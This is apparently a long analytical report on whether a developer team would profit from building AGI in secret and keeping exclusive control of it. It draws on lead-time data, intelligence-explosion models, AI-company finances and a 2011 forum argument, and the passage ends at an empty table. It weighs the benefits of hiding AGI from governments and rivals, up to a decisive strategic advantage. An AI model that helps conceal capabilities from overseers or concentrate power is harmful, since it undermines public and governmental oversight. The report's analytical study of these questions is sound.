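# Would exclusive control of AGI repay its developers for a secret project?

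## The question and the terms it needs

A team close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, can stay on the commercial path or go secret. On the commercial path, a publicly known company finishes the system, sells access to it and pays its people in salary and shares. In a secret project, the team hides its work and uses the finished system only for its own ends. The question is whether people who care mainly about their own interests would gain by going secret. Many developers also have other motives, and whether secrecy would be good for everyone else is a separate question.

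To repay its developers, a secret project would have to beat the commercial path, which already pays extremely well without AGI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei and six co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or a little over $21 billion each on average. The Paypers, in *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), expected the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper.

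Companies face a milder version of the choice whenever they finish a strong model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies have good reason to use their most capable systems themselves, because automating scarce expertise, including AI research, gives them an advantage too valuable to forgo. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere whether developers would release models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models in-house and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company, or expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version and keeping the full one. The most common reason given for holding a model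 back was that release would help competitors (12 interviews), while the most common reason for releasing it was the need for revenue and investors' money (10 interviews). Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field at large, but a team close to AGI has the same two reasons to weigh.

### AGI, weights and misalignment

The definition of AGI used here is demanding. It comes from AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Other definitions are less demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable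 work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A project that sells nothing would have trouble showing that it had met this threshold.

The answer depends on how strictly AGI is defined. If it means the artificial equivalent of a well-educated adult, a firm with the only such system has cheap labour, but its rivals can still hire people to do the same work at a higher price. If it means a system that equals the best virologist and the best chip designer at once, in as many copies as the firm's hardware can run, the firm can get work done that its rivals may not be able to buy anywhere. The strict definition therefore favours the secret project most. If exclusive control would not repay its developers under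 that definition, it is unlikely to do so under looser ones.

Physically, the team mostly has a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies the file can run the system, given enough suitable computers, so a theft ends the team's monopoly even though the team keeps its own copy.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. AI Futures Project distinguishes several ways this can happen. Training may give the system extra goals or fail to instil some of the intended ones. The intended goals may hold only until circumstances change. Or the system's concepts may differ slightly from its makers' in a way that turns out to matter a great deal. AI Futures Project also counts a system as misaligned if it works exactly as its makers wished but they were selfish or reckless. This report does not call that case misalignment and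 treats it as a success, because the developer got what it wanted.

### Secret and exclusive are different things

Exclusive control means that one group decides who may use a system and for what, and no one else has an equally capable system. A secret project hides its existence, or how capable its system is, from the public, rivals and at least part of the government. Either can occur without the other.

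| | Exclusive | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A company announces a model that no rival can match and keeps it for internal use | Several companies have comparable models and sell access to them |
| **Secret** | Outsiders do not know what the system can do, and only the group that built it has one | The public knows nothing, but a rival has copied the weights or built an equal system |

The known-and-exclusive case is close to current practice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that people inside them are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The public knows these models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more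 than 150 years. According to Mills, the internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, which is a higher threshold than AGI as defined here. Probably neither company has exclusive control in the strict sense. Each decides who may use its own model, but if the two models are about equally good, neither company has something the other lacks.

The idea of keeping the best tool for oneself is older than the present AI industry. It appears in *Fund UberTool?*, a 2008 thought experiment that long predates *AI 2027*, in which the reader plays a venture capitalist looking at a business plan. UberTool Corp proposes to spend millions on a set of tools that improve one another. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to make its own toolmakers more productive. The plan is exclusive but not especially secret, since the company is pitching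 it to investors. *Fund UberTool?* is sceptical of such plans because bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. It counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

AI Futures Project cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as an example of a secret that its keepers did not have to themselves. The project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear that Congress would cut off its money. They succeeded, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb using the knowledge its spies obtained, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. The bottom right corner of the table is the worst one for an AI developer, because the developer bears the burdens of secrecy without getting a monopoly.

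Secrecy also comes in degrees. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed generally used "internal" to describe models withheld from the public and from customers, but not necessarily from government agencies. AI Futures Project guessed that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that gap. Inside the company, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know. Each of them would be an insider, meaning a person who knows enough about the secret project to expose it. Outsiders would have little information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. Some months of secrecy about what a model can do are thus fairly ordinary, but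 hiding AGI for long enough to profit from it would require much more secrecy.

### The argument of 2011

The selfish form of the question goes back at least to December 2011, when snarles (2011) posted *Selfish reasons for FAI* on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. The post asked what kind of AGI researchers should build if they care only about things like personal status, curiosity and the well-being of loved ones. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, which snarles took to mean an AGI that understands human values. The post granted that friendly AI is the best choice for anyone concerned with humanity's future, and assumed that people could control an unfriendly one to some extent, but left open whether selfish researchers should want friendly AI too.

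The answer depends a lot on who controls the AGI once it exists. snarles reasoned that building AGI would probably take a team, which leaves three plausible outcomes.

1. The larger organisation that supports the team takes control at once. Individual researchers then have little influence on how anyone uses the system.
2. The technology spreads worldwide, which leaves them with even less.
3. The team keeps exclusive control for a short time. This could be "extremely rewarding for the researchers", but snarles thought it implausible unless the team could agree on a well-designed mechanism for enforcing coordination.

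The post then lists nine conditions that make friendly AI more attractive to a selfish researcher, and three of them directly concern exclusive control. Friendly AI looks better the harder it is for the team to ensure coordination, the harder it is to protect the technology from theft, and the less the researchers can gain from exclusive control. A friendly system might resist tampering, win public support or grow fast enough to defend itself without endangering its makers, so it offers some security to people who doubt they could keep control on their own. By the same reasoning, a selfish team would seek exclusive control when its members can hold one another to an agreement, the technology is safe from theft, and exclusive control offers large gains.

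These conditions affect one another. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* observes that if anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit and no strategic or military advantage. Weak security therefore reduces the value of building AGI, as well as adding a risk once it is built. Poor coordination can have the same effect, since a member who breaks with the group may be able to take the weights.

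Several readers objected to the word "friendly". One pointed out that a person's preferences may include harming others, and a system that serves such preferences can hardly be called friendly. A reader called snarles saw very little conceptual difference between an AGI that understands one person's values and one that understands some aggregate of everyone's. Another replied that building the aggregate is the hard part. If that reader is right, a selfish group has the easier technical job because it can skip that step. Nothing in the exchange suggests that making AGI serve a few people would be harder than making it serve everyone.

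The post has gaps as an argument about secret projects. It does not specify how short the "short time" would be, how large the reward would be, or what the enforcement mechanism might look like. It discusses exclusive control but not whether the team also has to hide. It also ranks the outcomes by how much influence the researchers keep, leaving out what they earn. Earnings matter more now than in 2011 because a researcher whose employer takes control of AGI may hold shares in the company. On Anthropic's numbers, the consolation prize can run to millions of dollars, so the rewards of exclusive control have to be correspondingly larger to tempt anyone.

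### Who the developers are

In the 2011 argument, "the team" is a group of researchers who share the same interests. In an actual company, the people who might count as the developers want different things, and when one of them loses control, another gains it.

Staff hold much of the knowledge and a modest part of the equity. They also have their own views about what the company should do, and employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Founders and executives are in a different position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's listing documents that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust that forms part of its governance. People in that position do not lose if the parent organisation takes control. They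 may then hold exclusive control themselves, with a larger group of colleagues shut out.

Outside owners want a return, and they cannot share in a project that nobody tells them about. Some have further reasons to dislike a secret project. Google, which develops rival models, and Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, were among the buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement. Owners and executives can disagree even on the commercial path. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to bend to "business or political pressure". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the same tension for investors, who hold shares in a company whose value depends on the continued spread of a technology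 that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm.

A state agency has no shares to sell, so it has no commercial path to give up. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that an American government project would aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, strengthen national security and prevent authoritarian regimes from seizing power with AI. Its officials may still have careers and ambitions to look after, but money is a poor measure of what they would gain from exclusive control. The political and military benefits matter far more to an agency than to a programmer with stock options.

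### The comparison

For any one of these people, the secret project is worth more than the commercial path if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. The expected gain is the chance of getting exclusive control multiplied by the extra value of having it, beyond what the commercial path would have brought. The expected loss is the costs of the attempt plus the chance of failure multiplied by the commercial rewards lost if it fails. A founder with $21 billion in shares and a junior engineer would get different amounts from the commercial path, so their sums differ even inside the same project. The same comparison gives a break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which the secret project is as good for a developer as the commercial path.

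A team could also choose not to build AGI at all. A commenter on *Self-improving AGI*, another 2011 LessWrong post, listed this option alongside building publicly and building secretly. A selfish team that is already close would give up both rewards by stopping, and stopping makes sense mainly if the team thinks the system is likely to hurt its makers.

This report first covers the length of the lead, which is the time by which the first developer is ahead of the next one to reach the same capability, because every benefit of exclusive control has to fit inside it. It then covers what exclusive use would earn compared with selling access, and what political and military power it could add, up to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. What such gains are worth to one person depends on that person's risk aversion, the preference for a sure gain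 over a gamble with the same average payoff. Next are the difficulties of secrecy, which include securing the project against leaks and theft, making agreements that hold the group together, and dealing with a government that may find the project and stop it or take it over. Misalignment and competition from other developers come last because they can change the payoffs of both paths at once.

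## How long exclusive control could last

Exclusive control of AGI can end without a leak or a theft, because a rival may develop it independently. Good security protects a secret project from spies and disloyal staff, but it doesn't slow a competitor who has never heard of the project.

### Independent discovery

A simple model gives a first estimate of how long exclusive control would last. Suppose n rivals are trying to build AGI and each succeeds at a rate of h per year, so a single rival would take 1/h years on average. If they work independently, their rates add up, and the first succeeds after an average of 1/(nh) years. With three rivals and a rate of one per year, the leader would have AGI to itself for an average of four months.

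The actual time alone can be far from the average. The leader is still alone after t years with probability e^(−nht). In the example, that is about 61 percent after two months, 37 percent after four months and 5 percent after a year, so a plan that needs a full year of exclusive use would fail 19 times out of 20. The leader would average a year alone if it had three rivals who each took three years on average.

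Real developers' chances of success are correlated, because they read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire each other's staff, and because nobody knows in advance how hard AGI is. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy, with each of the three rivals succeeding at a rate of two per year, or hard, with each succeeding at a rate of one every four years. The leader then expects two months alone in the easy case and sixteen in the hard one, or nine on average. The median is still only a little over three months, because the long leads in the hard case raise the average. The leader's success is also some evidence that AGI is on the easier side, which makes a short lead more likely.

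The constant rate is also a simplification. A rival that has already done most of the work is more likely to finish in the next few months than one that has just started. If all the serious competitors are close behind, the period of exclusive control is shorter and more predictable than the formula implies.

Secrecy could lengthen the lead by lowering h, since rivals would learn from an announcement that AGI is possible and might find it easier to raise money. AI Futures Project doubts that this matters much. In its essay on secret AGI, the author no longer thinks that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. If so, hiding the result would gain the leader little extra time.

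Public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, is a well-known case of a secret that outsiders rediscovered. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way of exchanging keys in 1974. The agency kept all of it secret and did not acknowledge it publicly until 1997. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a key exchange equivalent to Williamson's in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman came up with essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977.

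GCHQ thus had Cocks's method to itself for about four years and Williamson's for about two. It kept its work secret for some twenty years after that, but by then it was hiding only the fact that it had been first. It seems to have made little practical use of the discovery while no one else had it.

A single case cannot establish a rate, and this one is not a random sample. Secrets that nobody rediscovers tend to remain unknown, so the famous examples make rediscovery look more reliable than it is. For AGI, however, the comparison probably understates the chance of rediscovery. Very few people outside the intelligence agencies were working on cryptography in 1973, whereas several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build AGI. AGI also needs enormous amounts of computing hardware, which limits the number of rivals but not the effort each one makes.

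### How long leads have lasted

Figures on existing models give a better idea of the lead than guesses about h. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and recorded how long each top-scoring model kept its place. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. The 17 models that took the top spot after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

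A company can stay in front for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in a row, first with o1-mini, which led for 96 days, and then with o1. The length of the company's lead is more relevant to an AGI project, which would presumably keep improving its system. However, Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error, so a rival's model with a slightly lower score may be just as useful.

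Sometimes two companies reach a new level of capability almost together. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in cyberattack ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever seen, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks, after Mythos Preview. Judging by these dates, Anthropic had the ability to itself for a matter of weeks, although it may have had the model internally for longer.

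Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

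The lag in cyber skills is somewhat longer. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. A newer estimate, in an October 16, 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, does not continue this decline. It puts the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber skills.

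All these lags show how old a closed model the best open one can match, which is different from how long today's leader will stay ahead. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps of April 2026. After a joint British and American evaluation, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, then the strongest open model on cyber tasks, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Large jumps have taken longer to match before. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4.

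The measured lag of open models probably understates how long a secret project could keep exclusive control. The lag is counted from the leader's release to the open model's release, so it leaves out the time a company has a new capability before announcing it, which AI Futures Project guesses is three to nine months. If open developers publish as soon as they finish, a measured lag of four months means that the leader had the capability seven to thirteen months before they did. Followers can also train their models on the answers of a leader's published model, a technique called distillation, but they can't do this if the leader doesn't release its model.

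But the leader's exclusive control ends when its nearest rival catches up, and that rival is likely to be another closed company. It may be holding back a model too, so the three to nine months of delay largely cancel out. A lead of two months to a year is plausible. The shorter end is more likely if several well-funded companies are close to AGI, and the longer end if reaching AGI takes a breakthrough like the one that kept GPT-4 ahead of its rivals for nearly a year.

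### How automated research changes the lead

A lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now if AGI speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader is four months ahead when it reaches AGI, and its research then runs at five times the ordinary rate. Over the next four months it makes 20 months of ordinary progress, while the rival, still working at the ordinary rate, reaches AGI. The gap is now 20 months of ordinary progress, although the rival is still four months behind on the calendar.

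If the rival's research also becomes five times as fast once it has AGI, the gap stays at 20 months. If the rival gets no such speed-up, perhaps because it has less computing power, the gap grows by four months of ordinary progress every month. In both cases, the leader has the only AGI for four months. After that, it still has exclusive control of a better system, so it can keep any advantage that comes from having the best system rather than the only AGI.

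Twenty months would be a large gap. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 20-month gap would be about 23 points, close to the 24 points between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. Progress five times as fast would add 70 points a year. By comparison, Epoch AI found that progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, roughly when companies began building models that reason at length before answering.

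Researchers disagree about whether research could become five times as fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think the speed-up might be even larger. They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and focus on one driven by software alone, since new chips and data centres take years to build. They argue that once AI systems can do expert-level research at about the running costs of today's models, one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The largest AI companies now employ thousands. The automated researchers would improve the software, which would let the same computers run more and better researchers.

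This loop keeps accelerating only if each round of improvements more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding the next. Chan and colleagues express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if r is below 1, holds steady at 1, and speeds up above 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

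Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published similar estimates. In its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that a software intelligence explosion, if one happens, would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A fivefold pace for a year lies between these two thresholds.

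Even on these estimates, the timing is unfavourable to a leader only four months ahead. In the simplest version of the model, the pace of progress rises slowly at first and then very steeply. If progress is ten times as fast as ordinary after 18 months, it is only 25 percent faster than ordinary after four. The table shows the gap, in months of ordinary progress, between a leader and a rival that follows the same path four months later.

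| Months since the leader reached AGI | No speed-up | Fivefold at once | Gradual rise to tenfold after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| 18 | 4 | 20 | 22 |

With the gradual rise, the leader gets almost no extra advantage before the rival also has AGI. The gap becomes very large more than a year later, if the rival has not found a better method, bought more computers or stolen the weights by then. The worked example therefore depends on an immediate jump in speed. Millions of automated researchers starting work at once might cause that jump, but a company that had been automating its research step by step would have had part of the speed-up before it reached AGI.

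Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more sceptical about the present strength of the loop. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements in two ways. They directly change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they indirectly help the search by making AI systems more capable. The researchers express these effects as elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. The indirect effect is the effect of algorithms on capabilities multiplied by the effect of capabilities on discovery. For acceleration to sustain itself, the direct and indirect effects must add up to more than 1, with computing power and the number of human researchers held constant. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1.

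Cunningham and colleagues then estimated whether AI meets the condition. To meet it, each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the gain at roughly 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), based on engineers' reports about their own work. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and note that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

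Progress could temporarily become five times as fast without the loop sustaining itself. But if each point kept raising research productivity by 9 percent, it would take about 19 more points to make research five times as productive, which is well over a year of progress at the recent rate. Even then, progress would be less than five times as fast if new ideas became harder to find.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that automating more research does not necessarily speed up progress by as much. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Yet Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The remaining three quarters of the work may be limiting the pace, in which case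 progress could accelerate sharply once AI can do that work too. But the constraint may also be computing power, which full automation would not remove.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on computing power mixed. If the experiments that test new ideas have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. The limit is much weaker if small experiments can predict what will work at full size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI can perform and the amount of research it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The second was more likely to be the bottleneck, with lower returns in 80 percent of the model's random draws. A rival with a slightly weaker system but far more computers might therefore do as much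 research as the leader, which would shrink the four-month lag.

A short lead also leaves little time for training. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a leader four months ahead has time for about one full run. It could keep improving the same model after its initial training, or find more efficient training methods, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

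Even a real gap of 20 months in AI progress may not put the leader 20 months ahead in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion more seriously, expect that laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the technologies that a superhuman AI designs. A leader could immediately use a better system to write software or break into computers. But a new drug or factory would probably take more than four calendar months, however good the design, and by then the rival would have AGI too.

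## What exclusive use would earn compared with selling access

A developer with the only AGI can sell access to it, or keep it in-house and earn money from the software, discoveries or trades it produces. Both uses require chips, and no developer has enough to do as much of each as it would like.

### Dividing up the chips

A developer gains from keeping a chip for its own use only while that use earns more than customers would pay for the same computing time. It will presumably start with its most profitable in-house projects, so each further project will earn less, until selling the computing time earns more.

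Suppose a developer has 100 chips, and customers will pay $4 a day for each. The best in-house use of a chip earns $10 a day, and each further use earns 10 cents less than the one before. The developer earns the most, about $580 a day, by keeping about 60 chips and selling time on the other 40. If it keeps all 100, it earns only about $500 a day, because the last 40 chips earn less than $4 each.

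A company that sells access can still reserve chips for any in-house use that pays better, so refusing to sell doesn't alone raise its income. Refusing helps only if sales would damage the in-house business, for example because customers use the system to compete with the developer or because rivals learn from it. In the example, the two plans earn about the same if selling access cuts the value of every in-house use by a fifth. Exclusive use earns more if the cut is larger.

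According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar spent. About $4.50 of that $7 was left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Anthropic said that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could probably have sold more at the same prices. It evidently expected its own use of the chips to be worth more than those sales.

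However, much of that use was preparation for later sales. Mowshowitz concluded from the listing documents that Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better models. Spending $6 billion on research in six months makes sense if thousands of customers will pay for the result. A secret project would need another way to recover the money.

Anthropic uses Claude heavily for its own work. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that in April 2026 the value of this use, at the prices customers pay, exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding share awards, for the first time. The value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Customer prices are a reasonable measure of what Anthropic gives up by using Claude itself when it has more buyers than chips, but they don't show what it gets in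 return. The company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, but this is weak evidence of how much the code earns.

### What limits each kind of income

A developer that uses AGI in-house still has to sell what it produces. Each market can absorb only so much before prices fall, so the developer would have to enter many markets to use all its chips profitably. Some of these markets also require physical assets. A new drug needs laboratories and clinical trials, and a new chip needs a factory. AGI could do most of the desk work, but people would still have to sign contracts, deal with regulators and run the sites. Every extra person makes the secret harder to keep.

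Customers also know their own businesses better than the developer does, so an insurer or a carmaker can find uses for AGI that an AI company would not think of. They also pay for their own failed experiments. Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, its five largest customers supplied only about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A secret developer would have to start or buy a great many businesses to replace such a wide range of customers, during a lead of perhaps two months to a year.

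The best opportunities may also be gone by the time AGI arrives. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu quotes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If a developer can raise the money to train an AGI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train a slightly weaker one, and made enormous profits in the meantime. On this view, competition for chips and researchers drives up the cost of building AGI until a successful project returns perhaps three times the investment, but not thirty. The argument assumes that investors see AGI coming and value it roughly correctly. If they don't, a team with an unexpected breakthrough could do much better.

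Competition limits income from sales more directly. OpenAI has cut prices on its cheaper models, according to The News International's *OpenAI seek to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion valuation*, and Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model reduced the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Some of these cuts come from better efficiency, so they need not reduce profits. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to keep paying for computing power even though its customers can leave at any time. Xu assumes in an example that a second seller of the same AGI would halve the total profit available. If the two sellers split the market equally, the first would earn a quarter of what it earned as a monopolist.

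A rival's AGI would reduce earnings from exclusive use too, because the rival could design similar drugs or make similar trades. Exclusive use may therefore delay competition, but it wouldn't prevent it. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That is roughly $2 billion of its $33 billion in revenue over nine months. Some of these customers were probably other AI companies training their models on Claude's answers, which would have helped them catch up. A seller of AGI would have the same problem, though it could screen its customers or offer them a weaker version.

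### How much of the value an innovator keeps

Even a successful innovator usually gets little of the value it creates. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of their innovations to society. Most of the rest goes to consumers. Using data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he put the innovator's initial share at around 7 percent and judged that the extra profits shrink by around 20 percent a year as competitors catch up. At that rate, a 7 percent share falls to 2.3 percent after five years.

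Exclusive use might raise this share. A company that sells access charges about the same price for an hour of AGI work whether the customer uses it to tidy a spreadsheet or to discover a valuable drug. If the company discovers the drug itself, it can patent it and keep the profit. Rivals also can't study a system they have never used, so the profits may last longer.

But the developer would take a larger share of a smaller total. If exclusive use created only a tenth as much value as open sales, the developer would need to keep 22 percent of it to do as well as an ordinary innovator. Buyers of its drugs and software would still get much of the benefit. In-house use doesn't guarantee a large share, because Nordhaus's estimate covers technological change throughout the business economy, including better production methods that firms used without selling.

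The 2.2 percent is an average over half a century, and AI companies may do better. Anthropic's listing documents cite a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, which Anthropic considers probably too low. If all of that were social benefit and AI innovators captured Nordhaus's 2.2 percent, they would together receive about $500 billion, around a fifth of the recent combined valuation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors apparently expect these companies to keep an unusually large share, or expect AI to be worth far more after 2031. If the companies do keep a larger share, selling access would earn more than the historical average suggests, and exclusive use would have less to add.

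### The Medallion fund

Financial trading is an exception to Nordhaus's pattern, because a trader has no customers to share the gains with, and much of the profit comes from other traders. It also provides the best-known example of a private company profiting from a valuable method it kept to itself. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician James Simons, has traded with statistical models through its Medallion fund since 1988. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts the fund's average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at 66 percent before fees and 39 percent after them. Its trading profits over those years totaled more than $100 billion.

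Renaissance stopped taking new outside investors into its Medallion fund in 1993, and by about 2005 it had returned the remaining outsiders' money. Since then the fund has mainly served current and former employees. Its fees reached 5 percent of assets and 44 percent of profits, but they went to the firm that many of the investors worked for and partly owned. Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders, which use different and generally slower strategies. In 2020, Medallion gained 76 percent while the funds for outsiders lost money, according to *Institutional Investor*.

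Outside money was of little use to Medallion because its strategies worked only up to a certain size. A large order moves the price against the buyer, so a fund that trades too much destroys the small price differences it exploits. Renaissance therefore held the fund at around $10 billion in the 2010s and paid out profits instead of letting them accumulate. In terms of the chip example, the best in-house uses were extremely profitable and the next best were not. Selling the method would have been worse than taking outside money, since every buyer would have competed for the same trades.

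An AGI developer could copy Medallion's business more easily than most others, because trading needs no factory and the developer wouldn't have to tell buyers how it chose its trades. But Medallion's 66 percent return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, so a four-month lead would bring in only about $2 billion. AGI might find many more profitable strategies in markets that Medallion never entered. A developer that earned ten times as much as Medallion would make $66 billion a year, about the same as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. The trading income would be worth more, because nearly all of it would be profit, whereas Anthropic spent more than it took in that quarter. But the developer would need about $100 billion to trade with, unless its returns were higher than Medallion's.

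Medallion is also a highly selected example, since many funds with clever models have failed, and Renaissance had decades to improve its methods. Renaissance kept those methods secret but not its existence or its success, so outsiders knew it had exclusive use of something valuable. An AGI developer would have to make its money much faster, and either explain where the money came from or hide the profits too.

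### The income and investment that secrecy would give up

Selling access now brings in far more than Medallion did. Anthropic's unaudited third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The News International reported that OpenAI has told investors its revenue reached an annual rate of $50 billion and should reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, put the rate close to $70 billion already at the start of October, so $50 billion is the safer figure.

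The two companies' valuations are more alike. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion including staff options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI's latest valuation was $1.25 trillion, as reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

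| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
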